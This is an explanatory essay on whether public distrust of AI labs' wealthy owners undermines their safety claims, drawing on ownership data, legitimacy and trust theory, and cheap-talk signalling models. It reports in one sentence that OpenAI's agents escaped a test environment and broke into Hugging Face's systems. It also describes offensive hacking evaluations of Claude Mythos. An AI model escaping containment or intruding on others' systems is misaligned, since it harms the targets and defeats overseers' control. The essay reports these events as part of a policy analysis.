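# Does public distrust of AI's wealthy owners undermine the legitimacy of AI companies' safety claims?

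## Lab safety claims, who owns the labs, and what legitimacy means

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They test their own models for danger and publish the results, which provide much of what outsiders know about a given model's risks. A safety claim is a lab's public statement that a model, a safeguard or a company practice meets some standard of safety. The labs' founders, staff and investors have made very large fortunes, and many people believe that AI mainly enriches those who own it. People disagree about how that belief affects the legitimacy of the labs' safety claims, and about how it should.

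Anthropic, for example, released a model called Claude Opus 5 in the summer of 2026. In the system card, the technical document that a lab publishes alongside a new model, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 "does not cross the automated AI R&D capability threshold" in the company's own safety policy. A model crosses that threshold when it could do enough AI research to speed up the development of its successors. Anthropic judged Opus 5 about as good at such work as an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. It also rated overall "alignment risk", the danger that a model acts on aims its makers never intended, as very low. It based much of that rating on its earlier rating of Claude Fable 5, which was also very low, because it found Opus 5 no more capable overall and its tests revealed no new worrying traits.

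Anthropic set the threshold, ran the evaluations and decided what they meant, though outsiders contributed some of the evidence. According to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a machine-written digest of Anthropic's documents and so only a rough guide, the company draws on its own benchmarks, outside red-team exercises (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and external experts. According to the same digest, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision after colleagues have commented. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, would take over that post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

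Checking the result from outside is harder. Anyone can rerun public benchmarks on Opus 5, but the finding about AI research compares the model with Anthropic's own staff, and nobody outside the company sees enough of their work to repeat the comparison. Readers can look for inconsistencies, which is a much weaker check. In a change log for the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 system card, Anthropic (2026) corrected its summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match a later section, and admitted that it had misdescribed how it graded one benchmark. Anthropic deserves some credit for logging these errors publicly, but a careful reader could have noticed that the two ratings differed without being able to tell which was right.

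### The forms a safety claim takes

A system card covers one release, often in more than 200 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one underlying model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards. The claim that Fable is safe to release therefore rests partly on the model and partly on its extra safeguards working.

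The cards rely on safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which tests and safeguards apply as a lab's models grow more capable. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. A phrase like "does not cross the threshold" has meaning only relative to one of these documents, which the company wrote and can change.

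Labs have also made voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, in part with independent experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold a model back if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Whether the companies kept these promises can be checked against the public record, but the answer is disputed. In 2025 California made it a legal duty for the largest developers to publish a framework, though each company still writes its own.

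Most of what labs publish about safety is self-reporting: findings about their own conduct or products that no outsider has checked. A third-party audit requires an outside body with access to non-public information to examine the company's claims. Whether an invited red team counts as an audit depends on what the lab lets its members see and whether they can publish a conclusion the lab dislikes.

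### Reassurances and warnings

Labs also warn the public that AI is dangerous, sometimes in the same announcement as a reassurance that a system is safe enough. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported that its own automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deception, but it also wrote that models of this class "present significant risks".

People do not always agree on which of the two they are reading. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing included warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down the danger in the same filing by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as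 much like a normal business as possible.

The distinction between reassurances and warnings matters because listeners guess at a speaker's motives. The commercial motive for a reassurance is easy to see, since a company that calls its product safe can sell it. A warning can also serve the company, even though it appears to go against its interest. Risk warnings in a prospectus protect a company against lawsuits from investors, and some people hear talk of dangerous power as advertising for a powerful product. Someone who thinks a lab speaks only for money can therefore dismiss both kinds of statement, while someone less suspicious may believe the warnings and doubt the reassurances. A finding about how the public receives one kind may not hold for the other.

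### Who owns and controls the labs in late 2026

A share in a company can carry a claim on profits, a vote, or both. The leading labs separate claims on profits from voting power more than most companies do.

Anthropic has traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. Its public offering raised gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and it sold a further $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both stakes are slightly smaller once the underwriters' extra shares are counted, and neither carries a vote on general matters. Five of the seven private buyers already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so they stand to gain from its growth both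 as suppliers and as shareholders.

Anthropic's seven founders each hold stock worth about $20 billion on paper, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Each also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. Together they own roughly an eighth of the company, a stake worth less than half of what Amazon and Google hold. All seven have pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy, but the pledge is not legally binding.

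Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold, through a joint company, a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg notes that they would keep their say over that vote even if they gave away 98 percent of their other stock. Anthropic says in the filing that members of the public who buy ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees the company describes as financially disinterested, elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

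OpenAI is still not publicly traded. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By December it had delayed the listing to the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had lowered both figures when investors showed less interest than it expected. The latest full ownership breakdown in OpenAI's *Our structure* dates from October 2025, and later fundraising may have changed it. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation then held 26 percent, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent.

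The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every member of OpenAI's corporate board and can replace them at any time. This counts against the view that a few rich shareholders run the lab for themselves. But almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporate board, and the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. According to figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its stake and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year.

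Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026 and then went public, raising $75 billion on the Nasdaq in June, as Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reported. Musk controls SpaceX, which told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that his shares, with ten votes each, would let him decide matters that need shareholder approval and elect a majority of the board. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, where the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. Alphabet and Meta have both traded publicly for years.

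The popular view of who owns the labs is close to right about control, though OpenAI doesn't fit it neatly, and less right about money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold some of the largest stakes, and millions of savers own small shares of these companies through funds. Tech Times noted that certain index funds had to buy SpaceX stock within ten trading days of its listing, whether or not their customers wanted it. Those savers share in the profits but have almost no say in what a lab tells the public about safety.

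### Perceived and normative legitimacy

The sociologist Mark Suchman gave the standard definition of legitimacy in organizational research in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). He defined it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some society. A lab that reports on its own models has this perceived legitimacy if the public accepts its right to decide on a release or to certify a fact about risk.

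Suchman distinguished three grounds on which people grant such acceptance. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from believing that the organization serves their interests. Moral legitimacy comes from believing that it does the right thing in the right way, judged by its procedures and structure as well as its results. Cognitive legitimacy comes from taking the organization for granted. A belief that AI mainly enriches its owners most obviously weakens pragmatic legitimacy, because people who expect no benefit from a company have little reason to accept it. It can also weaken moral legitimacy, because a person may think it improper for anyone to assess a product they profit from, even when the assessment is correct.

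None of this settles whether a lab deserves public acceptance, which is a question of normative legitimacy. The public can trust a lab more or less than it deserves. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate over a person if following its directives would help that person act on the reasons that already apply to them better than working things out alone would. Raz was writing chiefly about authorities that tell people what to do, but the idea also applies to experts who tell people what is true. A lab's safety claims about Opus 5 would deserve acceptance if people who relied on them ended up closer to the truth than they otherwise would.

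Most people have no way to assess an AI model, so a lab could pass Raz's test without being very reliable. The comparison that matters in practice is with other sources they might rely on, such as a government institute or an independent auditor. Scott Hershovitz raised a deeper difficulty in a 2003 article, *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*. He argued that Raz's test looks at how good the directives are, whereas the legitimacy of democratic institutions also depends on how they reach decisions. If that holds for labs, a company could be right about every model it tested and still lack the standing to judge its own products.

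### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Trust is a narrower notion than legitimacy. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. This definition fairly accurately describes the position of a member of the public faced with the Opus 5 finding. The paper distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is the set of qualities in the other party that give grounds for trust, and divides those qualities into ability, benevolence and integrity.

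Ability means skill within a particular domain. A manager may trust an analyst with technical work but not with an important customer, and a lab that excels at building models isn't necessarily good at measuring how dangerous they are. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the truster, and the 1995 definition adds "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity means sticking to principles the truster finds acceptable, so consistency alone is not enough. Mayer and his co-authors argued that a party committed solely to seeking profit, whatever the consequences, would not count as having integrity unless the truster accepted that principle.

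A belief about who profits from AI therefore bears on benevolence almost by definition. It also bears on integrity, since a person who thinks the owners' returns come first will wonder whether a lab would publish a result that delayed a launch. Safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards or a later release when a model crosses a threshold, and both cost money. The belief implies nothing directly about ability, since owning shares does not make Jared Kaplan worse at reading an evaluation. Any effect on ability would be indirect. Commercial pressure might cut the time for testing, or the same revenue might pay for better testers and more computing power to run the tests.

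People can therefore think a lab is able to measure the risk but doubt that it would tell them the answer. Pollsters who ask only whether respondents "trust AI companies" cannot separate that doubt from a low opinion of the labs' science. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman were also modeling trust between people who work together and can watch each other over time. Most of the public has no such history with Anthropic or OpenAI, and may have to judge the companies' motives from little more than news about who got rich.

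Polls and experiments can test whether distrust of the owners lowers belief in what labs claim about safety. People might distrust the owners and still believe the test results, or disbelieve the results for reasons unrelated to money, such as a general dislike of the technology. Whether distrust ought to lower belief is a separate question that polls and experiments cannot settle. It depends on whether the owners' interest makes the claims less likely to be true, and on whether accuracy is enough to entitle a company to certify itself.

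## The view that distrust of the owners discredits their safety claims

Many people who dismiss the labs' safety claims first point to the owners' wealth. The cartoonist David Horsey (2026) made this argument in *Self-policing will not protect us from AI*, two days after President Trump hosted a group of AI executives at the White House. He wrote that government agencies watch over food, pollution and the stock market because some people will always cheat and harm others to get "just a little bit richer". He asked why "the billionaires who are inventing a technology" that could demolish civilization should face no such limits.

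American voters hold a broader version of this suspicion, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides from March 2026. The firm, which measures how much political messages raise support for Democrats, argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat", in which a system already rigged for the elite uses new technology against them. More respondents distrusted than trusted the assurances the firm asked about, but these concerned jobs and prosperity rather than safety tests, and the firm attributed them to leaders in government and the technology industry together.

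Advocacy groups extend this distrust to safety claims. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Dozens of technology companies then announced a voluntary safety alliance. J.B. Branch, who directs AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, responded in the group's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that Americans "deserve more than voluntary promises" from companies racing to build powerful systems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Intercept in September that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

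Sarah Myers West, also of the AI Now Institute, has defended public distrust on different grounds, saying that people learned from "the past decade of tech-enabled crises". Her argument rests on the industry's record, so it would have some force even if charities owned every lab. Khlaaf's charge of a conflict of interest, if it is valid at all, should apply even to a lab that has never broken a promise.

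### The argument from interest

A lab's owners gain when it releases a model and lose when it holds one back. Listeners know this, so they expect the lab to call a model safe if it is safe, and usually even if it isn't. They therefore learn little from the lab's claim that a model is safe.

How much a lab's safety claim should raise a listener's confidence depends on how likely the lab would be to make the same claim about an unsafe model. Call that probability q. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a new model is safe, and that a lab with a safe model always says so. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief after hearing the claim should be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q), or 1 / (1 + q). If q is 0.9, belief rises only to 0.53. If q is 0.2, it rises to 0.83. Two listeners can therefore hear the same claim about the same model and reach different conclusions only because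 they disagree about what the lab would have said if the tests had gone badly.

Distrust of the lab makes more difference when listeners start out more doubtful of its safety claim. If two listeners both start with a belief of 0.2, a reassurance raises it to 0.22 for the one who distrusts the lab (q = 0.9) and to 0.56 for the one who trusts it (q = 0.2).

In these examples, a claim of safety never lowers the listener's belief that the model is safe. Even if q is 1, so that an unsafe lab always claims safety, the belief stays the same. Distrust of the owners can therefore make a reassurance uninformative, but it gives no reason to treat the reassurance as a sign of danger. A person who hears "safe" and concludes "unsafe" needs another premise, such as that labs with safe models seldom say so.

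The owners' interest gives listeners a reason to think q is above zero, but whether q is closer to 0.2 or 0.9 depends on what happens to a lab that gives a false reassurance. Employees may leak the real results, customers may sue, or an accident may expose the claim. Critics therefore need to argue that these restraints are weak. Branch does so in Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, where he calls American protections "completely voluntary" and points out that no agency can investigate serious AI incidents. "Completely voluntary" is an overstatement, because California's 2025 law binds the largest developers and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a lab can still slant a judgment considerably without making a materially false statement.

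The argument covers promises as well as test results. When seven companies made their commitments to the White House in 2023, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute objected that the list dealt with problems "comfortable to business as usual". She said companies would almost certainly not volunteer for anything that affected their business models more directly. If a careless company would sign the same list as a careful one, signing it does not show which companies are careful.

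The owners' wealth matters less to the credibility of safety claims than Horsey's focus on billionaires suggests. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compared the labs with public companies, which can't audit their own accounts. That rule applies to rich and struggling companies alike, and a founder whose savings are tied up in a single failing product may be more tempted to distort the truth than one who already has $20 billion.

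The belief that AI mainly enriches its owners matters for a different reason. The public would accept some risk from a release if the gains were widely shared. But if the owners take most of the gains while everyone shares the danger, the owners and the public want different things. How much their preferences differ is the central quantity in the standard economic model of this problem.

### Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model

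Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much such a message can convey when the receiver knows that the sender's interests differ from their own. In their model, a sender who knows some fact sends a message to a receiver who doesn't know it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

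To apply their simplest case, let the sender be a lab and the receiver a regulator acting for the public. The fact in question is how safe a model is, t, which ranges from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (entirely safe), with every value equally likely beforehand. The regulator decides how freely the lab may deploy the model, a, also from 0 to 1. It wants a to match t, and its loss is (a − t)². The lab also prefers less freedom for a more dangerous model, but it always wants a little more than the regulator would grant if it knew t. This extra amount, b, is the lab's bias, and the lab's loss is (a − t − b)².

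Labs would not report exact figures honestly. If the regulator believed the figures, a lab with a model at 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6 and get what it wanted. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the lab would add more, and the figures would become meaningless. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behavior alone, the sender (here, the lab) divides the scale into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

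With a bias of 0.1, the lab can use two categories, "dangerous" for models with safety below 0.3 and "safe" for those above. A regulator who hears "dangerous" grants freedom of 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "safe" grants 0.65. A lab whose model has a safety of 0.2 wants freedom of 0.3. This is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the lab admits the danger, because overstating the model's safety would win it far more freedom than it thinks wise. The cutoff is 0.3 because a lab at that point wants freedom of 0.4, which is equally far from both options.

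The general rule follows from the same condition, that a lab exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides, that this makes each interval wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has width w, then N intervals have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table applies the rule to several values of b and shows what share of the regulator's initial uncertainty, measured as variance, the lab's message removes.

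| Bias (b) | Most messages possible (N) | Range of safety each message covers | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1; 0.1 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

If the lab's bias is 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from its statements and should ignore them. Below 0.25, the statements still convey some information, and at 0.05 they convey a good deal. The model therefore supports the critics' general point that distance between the owners and the public makes reassurances less informative. It supports the stronger conclusion, that reassurances are worthless, only if the distance is large. A lab's balance sheet does not show its bias, so the model does not settle which case describes Anthropic or OpenAI.

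Some critics take the harsher view that the owners want to release every model whatever the tests show. Wolitzky notes that if the sender always wants the same action out of two, no equilibrium conveys any information. This view seems more plausible for some harms than for others. A lab's owners could profit from a product that slowly puts other people out of work, but a catastrophe would also ruin the company and could kill them. They may still accept a higher risk of catastrophe than the public would, which is an ordinary bias.

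The regulator in this model knows the lab's bias and allows for it, so it is never fooled on average. The lab's reassurances become vague instead of deceptive. At a bias of 0.1, a lab calls its AI model "safe" whether the model's safety is 0.35 or 0.95. This vagueness also hurts a lab whose AI model really is at 0.95, which gets freedom of only 0.65 because the regulator cannot tell it apart from labs with much worse models.

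Distrust can also sustain itself. There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, has no reason to choose its words with care. Economists call this babbling. It can occur whatever the sender's bias, even between two parties with identical interests, so the fact that people ignore safety claims does not prove that the owners' interests made the claims useless.

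### Warnings as admissions against interest

The intervals widen toward the safe end of the scale, so the lab's bad news is more precise than its good news. At a bias of 0.05, the most alarming of the three messages narrows the model's safety to a range 0.13 wide, and the most reassuring one narrows it to a range 0.53 wide. Labs with middling models have a reason to pass them off as safe, so the most reassuring message has to cover many of those models too, while a lab gains nothing by making its model look worse than it is. Wolitzky explains the intuition as a sender being able to credibly "confess" to being the lowest type. The Bayesian example is an extreme case of this, because if a lab with a safe model never warns, a single warning lowers the listener's belief that the model is safe from 0.5 to zero.

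Some of the labs' strongest critics treat warnings this way. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups asked a California court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint relies partly on the companies' own acknowledgments that their technology could someday destroy humanity. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Branch urged the public to believe the researchers and whistleblowers. Coxon's warning was not cheap talk, because Coxon gave up a job to issue it.

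A company's warning about AI in general is harder to classify, because investors might hear it as a boast. Serazio (2026) made this argument in October in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Richard Seymour went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who talk of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model "a marketing post".

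Warnings may also help a lab against its competitors. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, described the reaction when four leading companies endorsed a possible pause in AI development. The White House adviser David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. A lab can also draft the rules meant to address the dangers it warns about. The journalist Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called a safety bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress "a remarkably self-serving one". The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

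If these critics are right, the model's result doesn't apply to such warnings, because it holds only if the lab wants to seem safer than it is. Suppose a lab with gravely dangerous technology warns the public 80 percent of the time, and a lab without it does so 60 percent of the time because warnings attract investors. A listener who put the probability of grave danger at 50 percent before hearing a warning should then raise it only to 57 percent.

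It isn't obvious that warnings are profitable, though. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* noted in March 2026 that frightening talk may work on investors but put off everyone else. It reported that several AI chief executives privately feared a movement to ban the technology, and it said the warnings could be honest. A warning can also be both honest and profitable, as the investor Gavin Baker suggested when he told his followers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surely sincere in proposing new rules that would also be good for his business.

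Branch also criticized another warning, a letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies described a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Branch attributed the letter to a "PR machine" and said it was hard to take the companies seriously. But most of the statement attacks their lobbying against regulation, and it argues that a threat this serious would demand binding rules. According to Common Dreams, Branch also complained that the companies' plan, which included public money for cyber defense and access to defensive AI for hospitals and utilities, would enrich Silicon Valley. These criticisms suggest judging the warning and the plan separately. The companies' interest is plainest in the plan, so a listener can discount it heavily and still take the admission of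 danger as evidence.

The statements that best fit Crawford and Sobel's result are narrower and rarer. If a lab reports that a particular model failed a particular test and delays the release, it loses sales without giving investors a vague promise of enormous power.

The pattern can reverse even there. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models a sender who first chooses what to find out and must spend resources to learn it. She always passes on everything she learns. In the version closest to Crawford and Sobel's example, a sender with an upward bias can be more precise when she recommends a larger action, which for a lab means more freedom. Labs choose which tests to run on their models, so the assumption that the sender chooses what to learn fits them fairly well. It also gives a different reason for suspicion, because a lab might report every result faithfully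 and still mislead people through the tests it decided not to run.

### Unknown bias and checkable claims

Crawford and Sobel assumed that the receiver knows the sender's bias exactly, but the public has to guess at the labs' motives. People who overestimate the bias ignore useful information, and people who underestimate it get misled. A listener who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2 should use the average, 0.55, and a reassurance then raises belief from 0.5 to about 0.65. News that the founders have become billionaires would raise that listener's estimate of q, while news that they have pledged most of their shares to charity, or that a charity appoints the board, might lower it. The model doesn't specify how large either adjustment should be, so the listener has to judge.

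A bias toward selling also discredits some kinds of statements more than others. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and cares only about making a sale. The seller can credibly say which is better, because either answer serves the seller equally well, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, a lab that wants customers for all its models might be believed when it ranks them by risk, even if nobody believes its claim that the riskiest one is safe. Wolitzky cautions that such results may be fragile, and a lab usually cares which model people buy, since the newest one tends to matter most to its business.

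The assumption that nobody can check the message is the more important of the two. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end are models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. In those models, a lab with good results has an incentive to publish them, and listeners can treat silence as bad news, however greedy they believe the owners to be. Between the two ends, lying is possible but costly. Kartik found equilibria in which senders with the worst news reveal it, while listeners cannot fully distinguish among those with better news, much as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

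Most safety claims fall somewhere between those outsiders can fully check and those they can't check at all. Distrust of the owners is a weak reason to doubt Claude Opus 5's scores on public benchmarks, which outsiders can rerun, but a strong reason to doubt Anthropic's comparison of the model with its own research staff. It does not justify rejecting a whole system card.

None of these models addresses the second part of Khlaaf's complaint to The Intercept. She called it a "subversion of democratic processes" for labs to take over decisions about risk when lives are at stake. Like Hershovitz's objection to Raz, hers is about who has the right to judge, however accurate the judgments are.

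## The view that safety claims should be judged on evidence, whoever owns the lab

The size of Jared Kaplan's fortune doesn't affect whether Claude Opus 5 crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. This reply to critics such as Branch and Khlaaf addresses only whether judgments about a model are true, not who has the right to make them.

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim only because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene occurred to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists still had good reason to accept the structure, because it explained the compounds they could make. Similarly, a lab with greedy owners can run a sound safety test. It is also a fallacy to accept a claim only because of its source, so having a charity appoint a lab's board does not make the lab's test results any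 truer.

The critics' better arguments avoid this fallacy because they conclude only that the lab's assurances are uninformative. Anyone who wants to know whether the model is safe still has to look at the tests.

Labs appeal to this view when they answer doubts with test results. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research and labs, answered doubts this way when the company released Claude Fable 5, citing internal evaluations, internal red-teaming and adversarial testing by outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, measured how well an Anthropic model could hack and did not discuss who owned the company. The law firm Stephenson Harwood described the institute's task as answering a factual question about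 the model, not assessing Anthropic's motives. Penn and the institute applied the principle without arguing for it, and a government tester may not need to take a position on ownership.

### When the source is fair evidence

When outsiders can't check a claim, they have to judge it mostly by how reliable the speaker is, so it is fair to ask who profits. In the earlier example, a lab's reassurance moved a distrustful listener from 0.5 to 0.53 and a trusting one to 0.83. Who profits matters less once outsiders can check the claim.

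Suppose an outside body then runs its own test, which 90 percent of safe models pass and only 10 percent of unsafe ones. If the model passes, both listeners' odds that it is safe rise ninefold, which brings their probabilities to 0.91 and 0.98. The gap caused by their disagreement about the owners shrinks from 31 percentage points to 7. A second independent test of the same quality would reduce it to about one point.

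The result depends on how well the test catches unsafe models. If the lab had picked an easy test that half of unsafe models would pass, the odds would increase only by a factor of 1.8, and the listeners would end up at 0.67 and 0.90. The owners' interest would then be relevant again, because it could have influenced the lab's choice of test.

Openness is also a matter of degree. Few members of the public could rerun a hacking evaluation even with full instructions, but they don't need to if somebody without a stake can do it and would speak up if the result failed to hold. Anthropic wrote in its report on the alignment risks of Claude Mythos Preview that it would ask internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate. That is better than redacting with no review, but readers still have to trust the company and the reviewers about the hidden passages, and they can reasonably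 ask who chose the reviewers.

### Costly signals and statements against interest

People who can't check a lab's safety claim can still learn something from what the lab gave up to make it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that an action can reveal a hidden quality if people who lack the quality wouldn't find it worthwhile to imitate the action. Suppose a lab that delays a product loses c in sales and gains g through publicity and customers' goodwill. If the lab cares only about money, it will delay when g is greater than c, but if it also puts a value v on avoiding harm, it will delay whenever g + v is greater than c.

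The delay therefore distinguishes the two kinds of lab only when c is between g and g + v. If g is $50 million and v is $200 million, only the conscientious lab would accept a delay that costs $100 million, but both would accept one that costs $30 million, because the publicity alone is worth more than that.

Statements against interest, such as a lab's embarrassing finding about its own model, work in a similar way. American courts admit some hearsay of this kind, reasoning that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. That reasoning fails if the lab expects to gain more from looking candid than to lose from the finding.

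Such signals are evidence of benevolence and integrity, but much weaker evidence of ability, since a lab can give up a lot of money for safety and still measure the danger badly.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and declined to make it generally available. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and that attackers could use the same skills. The company gave access to organizations that would use the model to defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, they included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 others.

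Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, dismissed Anthropic's message as "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in technology use safety as a reason to keep AI in fewer hands. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival and had an obvious interest in saying this, but rejecting the accusation for that reason alone would be the genetic fallacy again.

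The $100 million in Altman's joke matches the amount Anthropic had promised its partners in free credits for using the model. After the credits, the price was $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $125 per million output tokens. The credits make the joke unfair if taken literally, although they are also a common way to win customers.

The restriction was short. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone at double the price of its Opus models. On Altman's reading, the company lost nine weeks of general sales and got enormous publicity for a product it was about to sell, so g may well have exceeded c. On the other reading, Anthropic did as it had announced and widened access once it had built sufficient safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards passed risky biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.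 Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific work would also go to the weaker model. Paying customers dislike that, so the caution had a continuing cost.

A footnote in the system card also fits both readings. In it, Anthropic explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. An admirer can say that the company went further than its own rules demanded. A skeptic can answer that a publicity campaign would look the same, and that outsiders had no published standard to check the decision against. OpenAI's conduct is just as ambiguous. Soon after Altman's remark, it restricted access to a new security tool of its own, as Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* pointed out. OpenAI may have come to share Anthropic's worry, or it may have noticed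 how well the restriction had worked as advertising.

Outsiders had a better chance of settling whether the danger was real. The AI Security Institute had been running hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems. Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

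The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it couldn't tell whether well-defended ones were at risk. The institute later found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" its forecast of how fast hacking ability would grow, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

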